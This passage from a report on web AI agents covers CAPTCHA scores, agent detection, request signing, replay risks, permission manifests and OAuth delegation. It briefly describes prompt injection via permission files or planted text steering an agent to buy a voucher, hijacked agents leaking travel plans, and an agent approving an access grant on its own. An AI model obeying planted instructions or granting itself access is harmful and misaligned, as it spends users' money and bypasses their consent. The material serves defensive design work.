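Published CAPTCHA scores range from near zero to 90%, mainly because researchers have given different puzzles to different models. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses 225 puzzles of 20 kinds. *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs*, by Roundtable, a company that sells proof-of-human checks, covers the image grids of reCAPTCHA v2. For *HLL*, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) built ten types of puzzle and tested eight models on them. For *MirrorCAPTCHA*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected the CAPTCHAs in use on 2,095 websites and weighted each type by how often a visitor would meet it.

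| Test | Date | Models | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | May 2025 | Several, with OpenAI's o3 the most accurate | Best agent 40%; people 93% |
| Roundtable | Undated | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 | 60%, 56%, 28% |
| Song and colleagues, answer only | June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 | 90%, 74%, 70% |
| Song and colleagues, answer and process | June 2026 | The same three | 24%, 45%, 26% |
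| Wu and colleagues | July 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Pro and a small model trained on CAPTCHAs | Small model's weighted pass rate 9.4% higher |

The rows do not form a trend, because no two tests used the same puzzles or counted success in the same way. Roundtable allowed several attempts per visit. On single challenges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 47% of the simplest grids and none of those where an object could spread over several squares. An agent is therefore much more likely to get into a site that allows repeated attempts than to solve any one puzzle.

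The two rows for Song and colleagues explain much of the disagreement. In the stricter version, which covered eight of the ten puzzle types, a correct answer counted only if the recorded clicks and drags were consistent with solving the puzzle properly. On those eight types, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 88% to 24%. Most of its failures in the stricter version came from the check on behaviour, not the difficulty of the picture. The test did not reproduce the full detection systems of commercial CAPTCHAs, so these percentages do not predict results on a live site.

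Some puzzles remain hard for AI models even when only the answer counts. Ousat and colleagues cite *COGNITION* (2025), a test of seven models in which success rates on six kinds of puzzle stayed below 20%. The models often described the right object but clicked slightly outside it. Training may remove this weakness. The model that beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in the test by Wu and colleagues had only 8 billion parameters. *CaptchaArena* (2026) is a large dataset for training agents on interactive CAPTCHAs. Designers are responding with new puzzles, such as the motion-based one in *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (2026).

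None of the scores in the table comes from a model released in autumn 2026, so they probably understate what agents can now do. A CAPTCHA can still slow down crude scripts, but it is poor evidence that a person is present, especially since an attacker can buy a correct answer for less than a cent.

### How many alarms are false?

Suppose a site has 1,000,000 logged-in sessions, 2% of them from agents. Its detector catches 95% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the people.

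The detector flags 19,000 of the 20,000 agent sessions and 9,800 of the 980,000 human sessions. Of the 28,800 flagged sessions, 34% are human, even though the detector correctly classifies 99% of human sessions.

Most of the flagged agents are harmless too. If 1 agent in 100 is malicious, and the detector catches malicious agents as often as harmless ones, 190 of the flagged sessions are malicious, or about 0.7%. An operator who locked every flagged account would lock out roughly 150 legitimate users for each malicious agent stopped.

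The result depends heavily on how common agents are. In Packer's November 2026 count, agents made up 0.2% of visitors. At that share, the same detector would flag 1,900 agents and 9,980 people, so 84% of the flagged sessions would be human.

Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few agents. If agents again make up 2% of visitors, and a detector wrongly flags only 1 person in 1,000, people would account for about 5% of flags. The published tests are too small to show that a detector is this accurate. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the test set had about 110 human sessions. Even if a detector flagged none of them, its true false-alarm rate could be nearly 3%, and the uncertainty is greater because several sessions came from the same student. An operator would have to measure the rate on its own customers, for example by running a detector for some weeks without acting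 on its results.

### What detection can be used for

Even a perfect detector would not show who sent an agent or what limits it was given, and it would not catch a dishonest customer who bought the €140 voucher by hand.

Detection is most useful where a wrong answer does little harm. An operator can use it to estimate how much of the site's traffic comes from agents, to find pages where agents get stuck, or to offer likely agents an interface made for software. It can also help after an incident, by showing whether the disputed sessions all resemble one provider's agent. Signs that a session is automated can be one reason to ask for further proof before a risky purchase, but they are weak grounds for refusing the purchase.

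Blocking every recognised agent also weakens providers' incentive to sign their agents' requests voluntarily. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) found that about one site in five refused agents that declared themselves as AI. Most of the refusals disappeared when the same agent presented itself as an ordinary browser. Under those conditions, a provider that identifies its agents honestly loses access that a less honest competitor keeps. If more agents hide, site operators have to rely more on behavioural detection, which produces false alarms.

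## What does it prove when an agent signs its requests?

A valid signature proves that a request comes from somebody who holds the private key matching a public key published at a particular web address. If the site knows which provider uses that address, it can recognise the provider's agent without studying how the visitor types or moves the mouse. The signature does not prove that the customer sent the agent or agreed to what it is doing.

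Bots have usually identified themselves with a line of text in each request, the user-agent header, which any program can copy. Google's Gary Illyes says it takes 30 seconds to fake Googlebot, the company's search crawler (Rijo, 2026, *Faking Googlebot takes 30 seconds, Google's Gary Illyes says*). Network addresses are harder to fake, but cloud companies share them among customers and reassign them, so a list of trusted addresses soon goes out of date.

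### How Web Bot Auth works

Digital signatures use a pair of linked keys. The owner publishes the public key, keeps the private key secret, and uses the private key to compute a signature from a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the owner signed exactly that message, but cannot use the public key to sign another.

Web Bot Auth applies this method to web requests. Cloudflare proposed it in May 2025, and a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, adopted it as a group document on 1 September 2026. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current version. It is not yet a standard. In early September, the IETF still listed it as a working draft that the group had not sent for final approval.

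The process has five steps:

1. The agent provider creates a key pair and publishes the public key in a file at a fixed location on its own domain.
2. When the agent makes a request, its software selects certain parts of the request, such as the name of the site, and signs them with the private key.
3. The software adds the signature to the request, together with the web address that leads to the public key.
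4. The site fetches the key file from that address and keeps a copy for later requests.
5. The site takes the same parts from the request it received and checks the signature against them. If any of those parts has changed, the check fails.

A company that stands in front of the site, such as Cloudflare, can carry out the last two steps on the site's behalf.

Suppose a provider at agent.example runs the cloud agent that is looking for Sunday's flight. One of its requests might look like this, with the long codes shortened:

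```
GET /flights/sunday HTTP/1.1
Host: airline.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1790856000; expires=1790942400;
    keyid="Zt8...wE"; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:k3Jx...9Q==:
```

The first two lines are an ordinary request for a page. The other three carry the signature, and the label "sig1" ties them together.

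| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | The address that leads to the provider's public keys |
| Covered components (in round brackets) | The signed parts of the request: here, the site's host name ("@authority") and the provider's address |
| created, expires | The period of validity, in seconds since the start of 1970: here, noon on 1 October 2026 to noon the next day (UTC) |
| keyid | A code computed from the public key, so that the site can find the right key in the file |
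| tag | The purpose of the signature, so that a site can ignore signatures made for something else |
| Signature | The signature itself |

### What the airline learns from a valid signature

If the check succeeds, the airline knows that somebody with a key published at agent.example signed a request to airline.example. Meunier and Major state that a valid signature does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether the request is authorised.

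Anyone can register a domain and publish keys there, so a thief could run an agent from a domain whose name resembles a well-known provider's and sign every request correctly. The airline therefore has to know in advance which domain belongs to which provider. Even a familiar domain may be shared by many parties. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service on which other companies run their agents, signs browser traffic with one key for the whole service, according to Rijo's *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (2026). Amazon plans to add separate keys for its customers.

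A badly built check can also credit a request to the wrong provider. At a working-group meeting in November 2025, Jonathan Hoyland warned that anyone can publish somebody else's public key at their own address, according to minutes from the IETF (2025). The September draft requires agents to also sign the address, and sites to look up the address and key as a pair. Without that paired lookup, an attacker could sign with their own key while naming a trusted provider's address. A site that had already stored the attacker's key and looked up the key alone would accept the signature and record the trusted provider as the sender.

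A signature is no evidence that an agent is behaving well. The provider's software signs each request regardless of the model's output, so requests from a mistaken or hijacked agent still carry valid signatures.

The signature also doesn't show that the account holder sent the agent. An account thief who uses the same commercial agent as the customer gets the same signature. The draft lets a request carry two signatures, for example one from a user's agent and one from the rented browser it works in. But Meunier and Major point out that the browser's signature only shows that the browser forwarded the agent's request, not that the agent authorised it to do so. Proving the user's consent requires a separate mechanism.

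Signatures are still useful to the airline. They allow it to let a recognised cloud agent past a blocklist that would otherwise turn away a paying customer, to limit or block one provider's agent without affecting the others, and to know whom to contact when something goes wrong. In a dispute over the €140 voucher, a signature would support a customer's claim that an agent made the purchase. If the provider is known to sign every request, a missing signature would count against that claim.

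In general, though, a site cannot infer anything about a visitor from a missing signature. Meunier and Major warn against treating it as a sign that the visitor is a person, a bot or somebody with something to hide. They recommend similar caution when the site cannot fetch the key file, perhaps because the provider's server is down. The site should then treat the request as unverified rather than forged.

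### How somebody could reuse a signature

Encryption protects a request on its way to the site, but an attacker may still get a copy from a log file or a compromised intermediary. The attacker can then send the signature again, which is called a replay. To limit the damage, the draft recommends that a signature expire within 24 hours.

The signature in the example lasts for 24 hours and covers only the airline's host name and the provider's address, so it is valid for any request to the airline until noon on 2 October. An attacker could copy it from the harmless flight search and attach it to an order for a voucher. The signature alone would not give the attacker access to the customer's account, but a copy of the whole request would normally include the session cookie, which would.

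An agent can reduce this risk by signing more of the request, including the method, which distinguishes fetching a page from submitting a form, and the path, which identifies the page. Signing these doesn't protect the body of the request, which usually carries a form's contents, such as the voucher's value and the recipient's email address. To protect the body, the agent has to compute a code from it and sign that too. The draft leaves all this optional, partly because most automated requests only fetch pages. Purchases are an exception, so an operator that accepts them from signed agents has good reason to require a signature that covers the method, path and body.

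The draft lets a site refuse a request and specify what a new signature must include. The site can also require a nonce, a value meant for one use, and reject any signature whose nonce it has already received. This takes some work because the site has to store the nonces and check them across all its servers. Rijo reports that Cloudflare does not check for repeated nonces and instead advises agents to let signatures expire after about a minute.

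Patton (2025), an engineer at Cloudflare, wrote to an IETF mailing list in October that he and Hoyland thought the method might not be secure enough for this use. They proposed binding each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it, so that a copied signature would fail on any other connection. The September draft does not require this.

Stealing the private key would be worse than stealing a single signature, because the thief could sign new requests. The draft has no way to revoke a key immediately. The provider can only remove it from the key file, and each site continues to accept the key until its stored copy of the file expires, which takes up to a day in the draft's example key file.

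### Which agents sign

By autumn 2026, several large cloud agents signed at least some of their requests.

| Agent | Signing | Latest report |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | Signs its requests | September 2026 |
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore | Signs browser traffic with a key for the whole service | September 2026 |
| Google-Agent | Signs some requests | October 2026 |
| Meta's Muse | Signs a few requests, since about 12 October | October 2026 |

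Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* says the company is testing its use of the protocol. It advises sites to keep checking IP addresses and other older signals, because Google does not yet sign every request.

Meta began signing its Muse agent's requests without announcing it. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that DataDome, a company that sells bot detection, noticed the signatures. Muse sent most of the agent requests that HUMAN recorded in October. If few of those Muse requests were signed, probably at least half of all agent requests that month were unsigned.

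In August 2026, *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) advised public services and businesses to prepare for agents that work in a customer's own browser and do not identify themselves. Signing is also harder for these local agents. If a provider put one shared private key on every user's device, somebody would probably extract it. If it gave each user a separate key, every site could use the key to recognise that person.

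### Who decides which signatures count

Under the draft, any provider can publish keys, and each site decides how to treat them. But a small shop cannot investigate every address in its log, so it will probably rely on somebody else's list.

Cloudflare keeps the best-known directory of verified bots. It began accepting message signatures for the directory in July 2025 and added a category for "signed agents" that August. According to Cloudflare's *The age of agents*, an agent in this category must generally be directed by end users rather than a single company, run on a platform that signs its requests, and comply with Cloudflare's policy.

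Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* objects that this makes Cloudflare a gatekeeper. Providers have to apply, meet the policy and send enough traffic, and Cloudflare removes an agent from the list if its traffic stops. The article accepts these rules as reasonable quality control for Cloudflare's own customers. But because so many sites use Cloudflare's network, a new provider could be unable to get its agent listed, since sites block the agent for not being on the list and it then has too little traffic to qualify.

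Signing also raises a privacy problem. Each signature reveals to the site which company's agent the customer uses. If every user had a separate key, sites could track individuals across the web. Meunier and Major therefore advise that a key represent a company or product, not a person.

If all of a provider's users share a key, however, a site may have to choose between tolerating one user's abuse and blocking everyone who uses that agent. In November 2026, Cloudflare introduced a "Hashed User ID" that lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent (Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*). The ID could reintroduce tracking if it were the same on every site. Cloudflare also announced a coalition to take its ideas on agent identity to standards bodies, but did not name the members.

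### Anonymous Bot Authentication

Eric Rescorla was among those who, at the November 2025 meeting, asked the working group to define its use cases before going further. In July 2026, he and Richard Barnes published an alternative. Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, propose that an agent prove it belongs to an approved group without revealing which member it is. It works as follows:

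1. The agent registers with an "anchor", an organisation that checks whether the agent meets a published policy. The policy might require the provider to be a registered company or to own a domain. If the agent passes, the anchor gives it a signed endorsement.
2. On its first visit to a site, the agent contacts a "moderator", which the site runs itself or shares with other sites. The agent shows that it has an endorsement by means of a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing anything else.
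3. The moderator learns which anchor approved the agent, and that nobody has already used this endorsement with that moderator in the current period. It then issues an anonymous credential with a usage limit.
4. The agent presents this credential with later requests until it reaches the limit. The site cannot use the credential to link those requests to one another or to a particular agent.

The proof includes a code tied to the moderator's domain name and the current period, which stops an agent from collecting several credentials with one endorsement. A second attempt in that period produces the same code, so the moderator can refuse it. Different moderators receive different codes, so they cannot compare records to follow the agent. The agent uses a separate credential because a zero-knowledge proof takes too much computing power to repeat for every request.

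A site can therefore limit how much each agent does without knowing which agent it is, but it gives up controls that depend on identity, such as blocking a particular agent or auditing what it did. Rescorla and Barnes also acknowledge that two agents could exceed their limits by working together if they use different sites. If an anchor's registration is cheap and its checks are weak, one bot could obtain many endorsements. Attacks with stolen passwords would become harder to spot. Some of these losses may depend on the design, since Cloudflare expects that anonymous credentials could let a site block a specific malicious user without identifying them.

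The proposal addresses the tracking objection better than the gatekeeper objection. Anchors would decide which agents get an endorsement, and sites would decide which anchors to accept. Rescorla and Barnes compare anchors to the certificate authorities that vouch for websites' encryption keys, and think the system would be simplest with only a few anchors. A network company that serves many sites could become an anchor, which would put it in much the same position as Cloudflare with its list.

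Anonymity also matters less once a customer has logged in. The session cookie already identifies the customer, so an anonymous credential would hide only which agent the customer uses, and the operator might need that information in a dispute. The proposal seems better suited to public pages, where a site mainly wants to prevent overload.

The anonymous proposal is also at an early stage. Rescorla and Barnes warn that it has not had significant security analysis, and they note a possible flaw in the cryptographic design they build on. The IETF (2026) agenda for the group's meeting on 22 July allotted 40 minutes each to the anonymous proposal and the signature protocol, but the group adopted the signature protocol in September. In June, *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Cloudflare, Mozilla, Google and Microsoft were developing PACT, a related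 protocol for people's browsers that would verify legitimate traffic without tracking users.

### Telling agents the rules

A site operator that recognises an agent may still want to tell it which actions the site allows. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this with a file called agent-permissions.json. Like robots.txt, the file sits at a fixed location on the site, but its rules cover clicking and submitting forms as well as fetching pages.

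The file can contain three kinds of instruction. Resource rules state whether an agent may take a particular action, such as clicking, on specific elements of a page. They can also set conditions, such as a maximum of ten clicks an hour or confirmation by a person. Action guidelines are written in ordinary language and cover behaviour that isn't tied to a single button, such as sending unsolicited messages to other users. The third kind directs agents to an API, which Marro and colleagues consider nearly always better than clicking through pages.

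An airline could use the file to let agents search for flights freely but require the customer's confirmation before an agent presses the payment button. The agent's browser software can enforce this rule reliably by checking each click the model attempts against the file and blocking any that the file forbids. An action guideline is less dependable because the software can only add it to the model's instructions, and the model may not follow it.

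Compliance is voluntary in both cases. A thief's agent can ignore the file, and the airline cannot tell whether a person confirmed the payment. Marro and colleagues accept this, but they expect many providers to comply because sites would then be less likely to block their agents. They suggest that operators could then concentrate on the agents that break the rules. They have written software that lets agents read the file and a tool that generates it for sites. This shows that the format is practical, but not that providers will adopt it.

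Signatures would make the file more useful. If a signed agent repeatedly broke a rule, the site could complain to the provider or withdraw the agent's access. With an unsigned agent, the site might not know whom to hold responsible.

The file also puts users at risk, because agents read its guidelines as text and a malicious site could use them for prompt injection. Marro and colleagues advise agent developers to treat the file with the same suspicion as any other text on a website. The file contains the site's rules for all agents, so the airline cannot learn about one customer's €80 limit from it.

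### Checking that a language model is involved

Services built for agents have a different problem, because ordinary scripts can use them too. A script can send thousands of junk submissions at almost no cost, while an agent has to pay for a language model to process each one. A signature does not distinguish the two, since a script with access to the signing key can also sign its requests. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) therefore proposes a kind of reverse CAPTCHA that requires evidence that a language model is taking part.

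The site fills in a template with random facts about invented entities to generate a report of several hundred words, then asks a question about it. The site can compute the answer directly, while the visitor has to understand the text. Xu and Li gave the same 100 questions to eight language models and two simple scripts. The models answered 96.5% correctly overall, and their individual scores ranged from 85% to 100%. The scripts scored 21% and 4%. The models' median answer times ranged from 1.4 to 6.1 seconds.

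Xu and Li also tried to recognise agents from their behaviour, using 720 visits to a test shop by people, scripts and agents. Four classifiers had an average accuracy of 95.8% on tasks they had not been trained on. Two of them mistook about 13% of script visits for agent visits. Only twelve people took part, so these results are weak evidence of how well the method would work with real customers.

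The challenge makes abuse only slightly harder. A script can call a language model once to pass the check, then continue without it. More frequent checks would make this harder, but they would also slow down legitimate agents and increase their costs. Most of the models in the test were small and inexpensive, so an attacker would not need an advanced model to pass.

The method may help a service that receives large numbers of automated submissions. It would do little to protect the airline's customers, because an account thief's agent uses a language model too.

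## How can a user give an agent less than their whole account?

A user can ask the site to issue the agent a separate credential, valid only for certain actions, up to a certain amount and for a limited time. In the rebooking example, the airline would then know the customer's limit. This works well when an agent calls an interface that the site has built for software, but it does not restrict an agent that clicks through the ordinary pages in the user's logged-in browser.

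### Impersonation and delegation

An agent impersonates the user when it logs in with the user's password or uses the user's session cookie. In an example from Onofri, an agent entering public holidays in a work calendar asks for the user's login in its own browser. That login identifies only the user to the site. Delegation also identifies the agent and the scope within which it is acting for the user, so the site can refuse anything outside that scope.

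The OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, published *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) in October 2025. The paper argues that delegation should replace impersonation, mainly because logs today often record an agent's action exactly as they would record the user's. It also points out that a person who presses a button has expressed a clear intention, whereas an agent has to infer the intention from a loose instruction, a forwarded email thread or a photographed invoice. A site therefore has more reason to want a record of what the user approved.

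### An OAuth grant, step by step

OAuth is the usual method of delegation on the web. Anyone who has let a scheduling app read their online calendar has probably used it. Suppose a customer who pays in dollars wants an agent to move one flight for at most 100 dollars extra:

1. The agent's software sends the customer's browser to the airline's authorisation page. The request contains the software's identifier and the scope it wants, which here is to read bookings and change one flight, up to 100 dollars, for one hour.
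2. The customer logs in on the airline's own page, so the agent never receives the password. The page displays the agent's name and the scope, and the customer approves or refuses.
3. The airline sends the browser back to the agent's software with a one-time code, which the software exchanges for an access token. To stop an attacker from using an intercepted code, the software sends a value computed from a random secret in step 1 and has to produce the secret itself here.
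4. The agent attaches the token to every request. The airline's server checks that the token is genuine and still valid, and that the request is within the scope.
5. The customer can revoke the grant at any time from a page in the airline account.

Decoded, the token might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.airline.example",
  "aud": "https://api.airline.example",
  "sub": "customer-48213",
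  "act": { "sub": "https://agent.example" },
  "iat": 1790856000,
  "exp": 1790859600,
  "jti": "c81f...07",
  "authorization_details": [
    { "type": "bookings", "actions": ["read"] },
    { "type": "flight_change", "booking": "K7QX2P",
      "max_changes": 1, "max_extra": "100.00", "currency": "USD" }
  ]
}
```

The airline's login service issued the token ("iss") for use only at the airline's interface ("aud"). It identifies the customer ("sub") and the agent acting for them ("act"), and it is valid from noon to one o'clock UTC on 1 October 2026. The "jti" field is a serial number. The airline signs all of this, so the agent cannot raise the limit to 1,000 dollars without invalidating the signature.

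Basic OAuth scopes are labels, such as "bookings.read", with no place for an amount. The last field comes from an extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which lets a site define more detailed permissions. The airline chooses the terms inside that field.

To enforce these limits, the airline has to check more than the token's signature. The token stays the same after the agent changes a flight, so the airline has to record that the agent has used its one change. Its server also has to compare the limit with the price it is about to charge, not with a price the agent reports. The airline has to record revocations too, because a server that checks only the signature and expiry time would accept a revoked token until it expires at one o'clock. South regards timely revocation as largely unsolved in more complicated systems and suggests limiting how many operations a credential allows, so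 that a delay in revoking it does less harm.

### How far a scope protects the account

If the agent misreads the page and picks a flight that costs 140 dollars extra, the airline refuses the change. If planted text directs the agent to buy a gift voucher, the airline refuses that too, because the token doesn't cover vouchers. Both protections work even if the model fails to detect the problem. But the agent can still book the wrong flight for 60 dollars, and a hijacked agent can still copy the customer's travel plans and send them to a stranger.

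A dishonest customer would find it harder to deny authorising any change, because the airline has a record of the approval. They could still say that the agent chose the wrong flight.

An account thief who has the password can approve a grant for their own agent. If the airline doesn't cancel existing grants when the real customer changes the password, the thief keeps access. An operator that ends all sessions after a theft should therefore revoke all grants too.

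Delegation limits the damage from a leak at the agent provider, because the provider holds tokens instead of passwords and full sessions. Longer tasks weaken this advantage. An agent that watches fares for a month needs a refresh token, which is worth stealing because it lasts longer and can be used to obtain new access tokens. In the token theft that Anthropic reported, the attackers did not need anybody's password. A site can make stolen tokens less useful by tying each one to a private key that the agent must use with every request. South notes that FAPI, the OpenID Foundation's security profile for interfaces such as those banks use for transfers, requires this.

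A local agent in a logged-in browser may be able to open the approval page and press "approve" itself, much as Comet did when a file-sharing app asked for access to a user's email. The approval is therefore evidence of the customer's consent only if the airline asks for proof that the agent cannot supply.

The name on the page may also be false. Many agents connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which has adopted OAuth. According to South, MCP let any program register itself with a service without being linked to a real developer or company. A thief's program could then appear under a familiar name unless the site checked the software's identity separately.

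An instruction such as "move me to Sunday, but don't spend more than 100 dollars" also has to be translated into the fields of a token. South proposes that an AI system translate it into precise permissions, which ordinary software then enforces. The translation can be wrong, so the approval page should show the permissions as the site will enforce them, not just the customer's sentence.

Narrow permissions also mean more requests for approval. In one of South's examples, a marketing analyst tells an agent to reallocate an advertising budget, and the agent makes hundreds of calls within seconds. A person who had to approve each call would soon approve them all without reading them. But a broad approval in advance gives the agent more authority than it needs for most steps. One approval per task seems a reasonable compromise for the airline, because a flight change has a clear beginning, end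 and price.

Finally, the user can only choose from the scopes that a site offers. Email services support OAuth, but permission to read mail commonly covers the whole mailbox, including password-reset links for the user's accounts on other sites. Limiting the agent to messages from the airline would protect all of those accounts except the airline one, because the agent could still read the airline's reset links and login codes.

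### When one agent passes work to another

Many OAuth tokens identify the user and the client, which is the application that requested access. Because one application may run many agents, the client's name does not always show which agent acted. An on-behalf-of token identifies both the user (the "sub" field in the example) and the agent (the "act" field).

*OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Senarath, 2025) proposed a way for users to consent to a particular agent. The application includes the agent's identifier in its request for approval, so the airline can show it to the customer. The agent must then prove its identity before it gets the token. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, explains that the token names the user, the client application and the agent. No working group had adopted the proposal when its last version, Thilina and Dissanayaka's *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (2025), expired in February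 2026.

Responsibility is harder to trace if the travel agent gives part of the job, such as choosing a seat, to a specialist agent from another company. If the travel agent hands over its own token, the specialist can also change the flight, and everything it does will appear in the airline's log as the travel agent's actions. The specialist should instead receive a token with less authority. South calls this reduction scope attenuation and describes two ways to do it.

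With OAuth Token Exchange, the travel agent sends its token to the airline's login service and asks for a narrower one, perhaps one that lasts ten minutes and only allows seat selection on one booking, for up to 20 dollars. The new token can list the specialist as the current actor and the travel agent as the previous one. The airline can refuse the exchange, and it knows about every agent involved. This requires an extra request each time an agent passes work on.

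A macaroon is a type of token that its holder can restrict without the extra request to the site. It relies on HMAC, a function that computes a short code from a key and a message. Nobody can work out the key from the code.

1. The airline has a secret key K. It gives the travel agent an identifier, id, and the code c₀ = HMAC(K, id).
2. The travel agent adds the restriction r₁, "seat selection only", and computes c₁ = HMAC(c₀, r₁). It gives the specialist id, r₁ and c₁, but not c₀.
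3. The specialist can add another restriction in the same way. It cannot remove r₁, because for that it would need c₀.
4. The airline, which knows K, recomputes the codes in order. If the last one matches, it checks the request against every restriction.

A basic macaroon proves which restrictions apply but not who added them, so it is weaker evidence in a dispute. South also warns that there is no clear way to pass a revocation down a chain of such tokens. This seems manageable at a single airline, which can blocklist the original identifier because every narrowed copy contains it. It is harder when the chain spans several organisations, each with its own tokens and records.

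### Standards work in 2026

Most of this year's proposals combine existing parts of OAuth instead of inventing new ones. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft by a group that includes people from OpenAI and Okta, describes how to apply current standards to agents and where gaps remain. By 9 September, an IETF working group had adopted the draft as a group document.

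Two other drafts are still proposals by individuals. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) combines the user's consent with tokens that each work at only one service and for only one key holder. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026) adds evidence of the user's consent and delegation through several agents.

NIST, the US standards agency, is working on the same problem for organisations. In February it published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). According to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the paper drew more than 600 formal responses and NIST plans a demonstration project. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* describes the paper's subject as agents with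 access to enterprise systems. An employer can decide which agents its staff use and what those agents may access, but an online shop has no such control over its customers.

A shop can handle a simple task without waiting for these standards. South considers existing OAuth adequate when a consumer connects an AI tool to a service and is present while it works. OAuth has gaps when agents work for days unattended, act for several people at once or pass tasks between organisations. Current technology is enough for the rebooking, provided that the airline builds the interface and the agent uses it.

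### Agents that use the page instead

An agent given a limited token may not use it. The OpenID Foundation paper warns that agents operating a browser bypass all the traditional controls on programming interfaces. For example, an airline's programming interface might check the token and its scope, while its web pages check only the session cookie. If a customer approves a token with a 100-dollar spending limit but then lets the agent finish the job in a logged-in browser, the limit no longer protects them.

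South calls it nearly impossible to tell the actions of an agent using a user's credentials from the user's own. Wang and colleagues had more success detecting agents in their tests, at least when the agents didn't try to hide, but detecting an agent does not show what the user has authorised it to do.

An operator could apply scopes to its pages as well. After the customer approved, the airline would give the agent's browser a different cookie that could open the booking pages but not buy vouchers or spend more than 100 dollars. The server could look up the cookie's scope along with the account. Business services often do something similar when they give an employee a login with fewer rights than the administrator's. The airline would not need a new interface, but it would have to add a check to every important action. This would suit a cloud agent, which typically starts without an airline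 cookie. A local agent would still have access to the customer's full session in the browser unless the agent's software kept that session separate.

### The precedent of account aggregators

Banks faced a similar problem with account aggregators, services that collect a customer's data from several banks. Budgeting services such as Mint asked customers for their bank passwords, logged in as them and copied balances and transactions from the pages, a practice known as screen scraping. This let customers see all their money in one place, but the passwords often allowed the services to move money too, when they needed only to read the accounts.

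In late 2015, several large American banks, including JPMorgan Chase, blocked or slowed some of these services, citing security and the load on their servers. Customers' budgeting apps stopped updating. Over the following years, large banks and aggregators negotiated agreements under which the customer logged in at the bank and the aggregator received a token.

The European Union's second Payment Services Directive, which applied from January 2018, required banks to give outside firms access to payment accounts when the customer agreed, whether or not the firm had a contract with the bank. Firms that only read account data had to register with a national authority, and firms that started payments needed a licence. Both had to carry insurance or a comparable guarantee. From September 2019, detailed security rules also required the firms to identify themselves to the bank with a digital certificate.

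Those rules let a bank either build a separate interface for the firms or admit them to the customers' own online banking, as long as the firms identified themselves there. A firm using the second option closely resembles a browser agent that signs its requests. European regulators therefore treated a firm's use of the ordinary page as a problem only when the bank could not recognise the firm or hold it responsible.

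The United States has a similar rule, but it is not in force. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) finalised it in October 2024 under Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data*, banks with at least 850 million dollars in assets, and some other companies, must make customers' financial data available electronically to the customers and the third parties they authorise. The data include 24 months of transactions and the terms of the account. The rule generally prohibited fees for this access, and the largest institutions were due to comply by April 2026.

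Banks sued, and the CFPB's new leadership declined to defend the rule. On 29 October 2025, a federal court in Kentucky suspended the compliance dates, according to the CFPB's *Personal financial data rights* page. The judge thought the banks would probably win, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Likely to Take Quicker Route in Revising Open Banking Rule*. The CFPB had already begun to reconsider the rule. Its request for comments drew 13,979 letters, thousands of them form letters, according to American Banker's *Court halts compliance with CFPB's final open banking rule*.

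In the most recent reported step, the CFPB sent a new proposal to the White House for review in August 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026) reported that the contents were not public at the time. The CFPB had earlier asked whether banks should be allowed to charge for access and who counts as a consumer's authorised representative. Fees have received most of the attention, but the question about representatives matters more for agents because the answer could determine whether an agent provider may request a customer's bank data.

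### What carries over to ordinary websites

The technical solution carries over to agents almost unchanged. The customer logs in at the institution that holds the account, and the outside firm identifies itself and receives a limited token that the customer can revoke. The history also suggests that blocking outside firms does not by itself remove demand for their services, because customers wanted budgeting services enough to hand over their bank passwords.

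A European bank that receives a request from an unfamiliar firm can check the firm's certificate and look the firm up in a public register of licensed firms. The airline has no comparable register of agent providers, so it has to rely on a private list, such as Cloudflare's, or on its own judgement.

Most sites also have no legal duty to admit a customer's agent. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that sites should have one. In their view, an agent acting for a user is only exercising a right the user already has, so there should be a strong presumption against blocking an agent that has properly identified itself. The argument is most persuasive when the agent does roughly what the customer could have done by hand, as in the rebooking. It is weaker when automation changes the effect on others, for example when thousands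 of agents check the same flight every minute. Pattison and colleagues allow for such cases by letting sites restrict access to prevent concrete harms, as long as they use the least restrictive means.

Banks also perform much the same few functions, such as showing a balance, listing transactions and making a payment. Even so, the Kansas City Fed's *Open Banking* lists a lack of standardisation among the obstacles in the United States. Airlines have fare rules, upgrades and air miles, while shops have returns, subscriptions and discount codes, and each would need its own scope. The American rule is an especially incomplete model because it mainly covers access to data. Changing a flight is more like starting a payment, which the European rules cover.

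### Would sites build it?

One can object that sites have little reason to build such access and that agents will keep using the page anyway.

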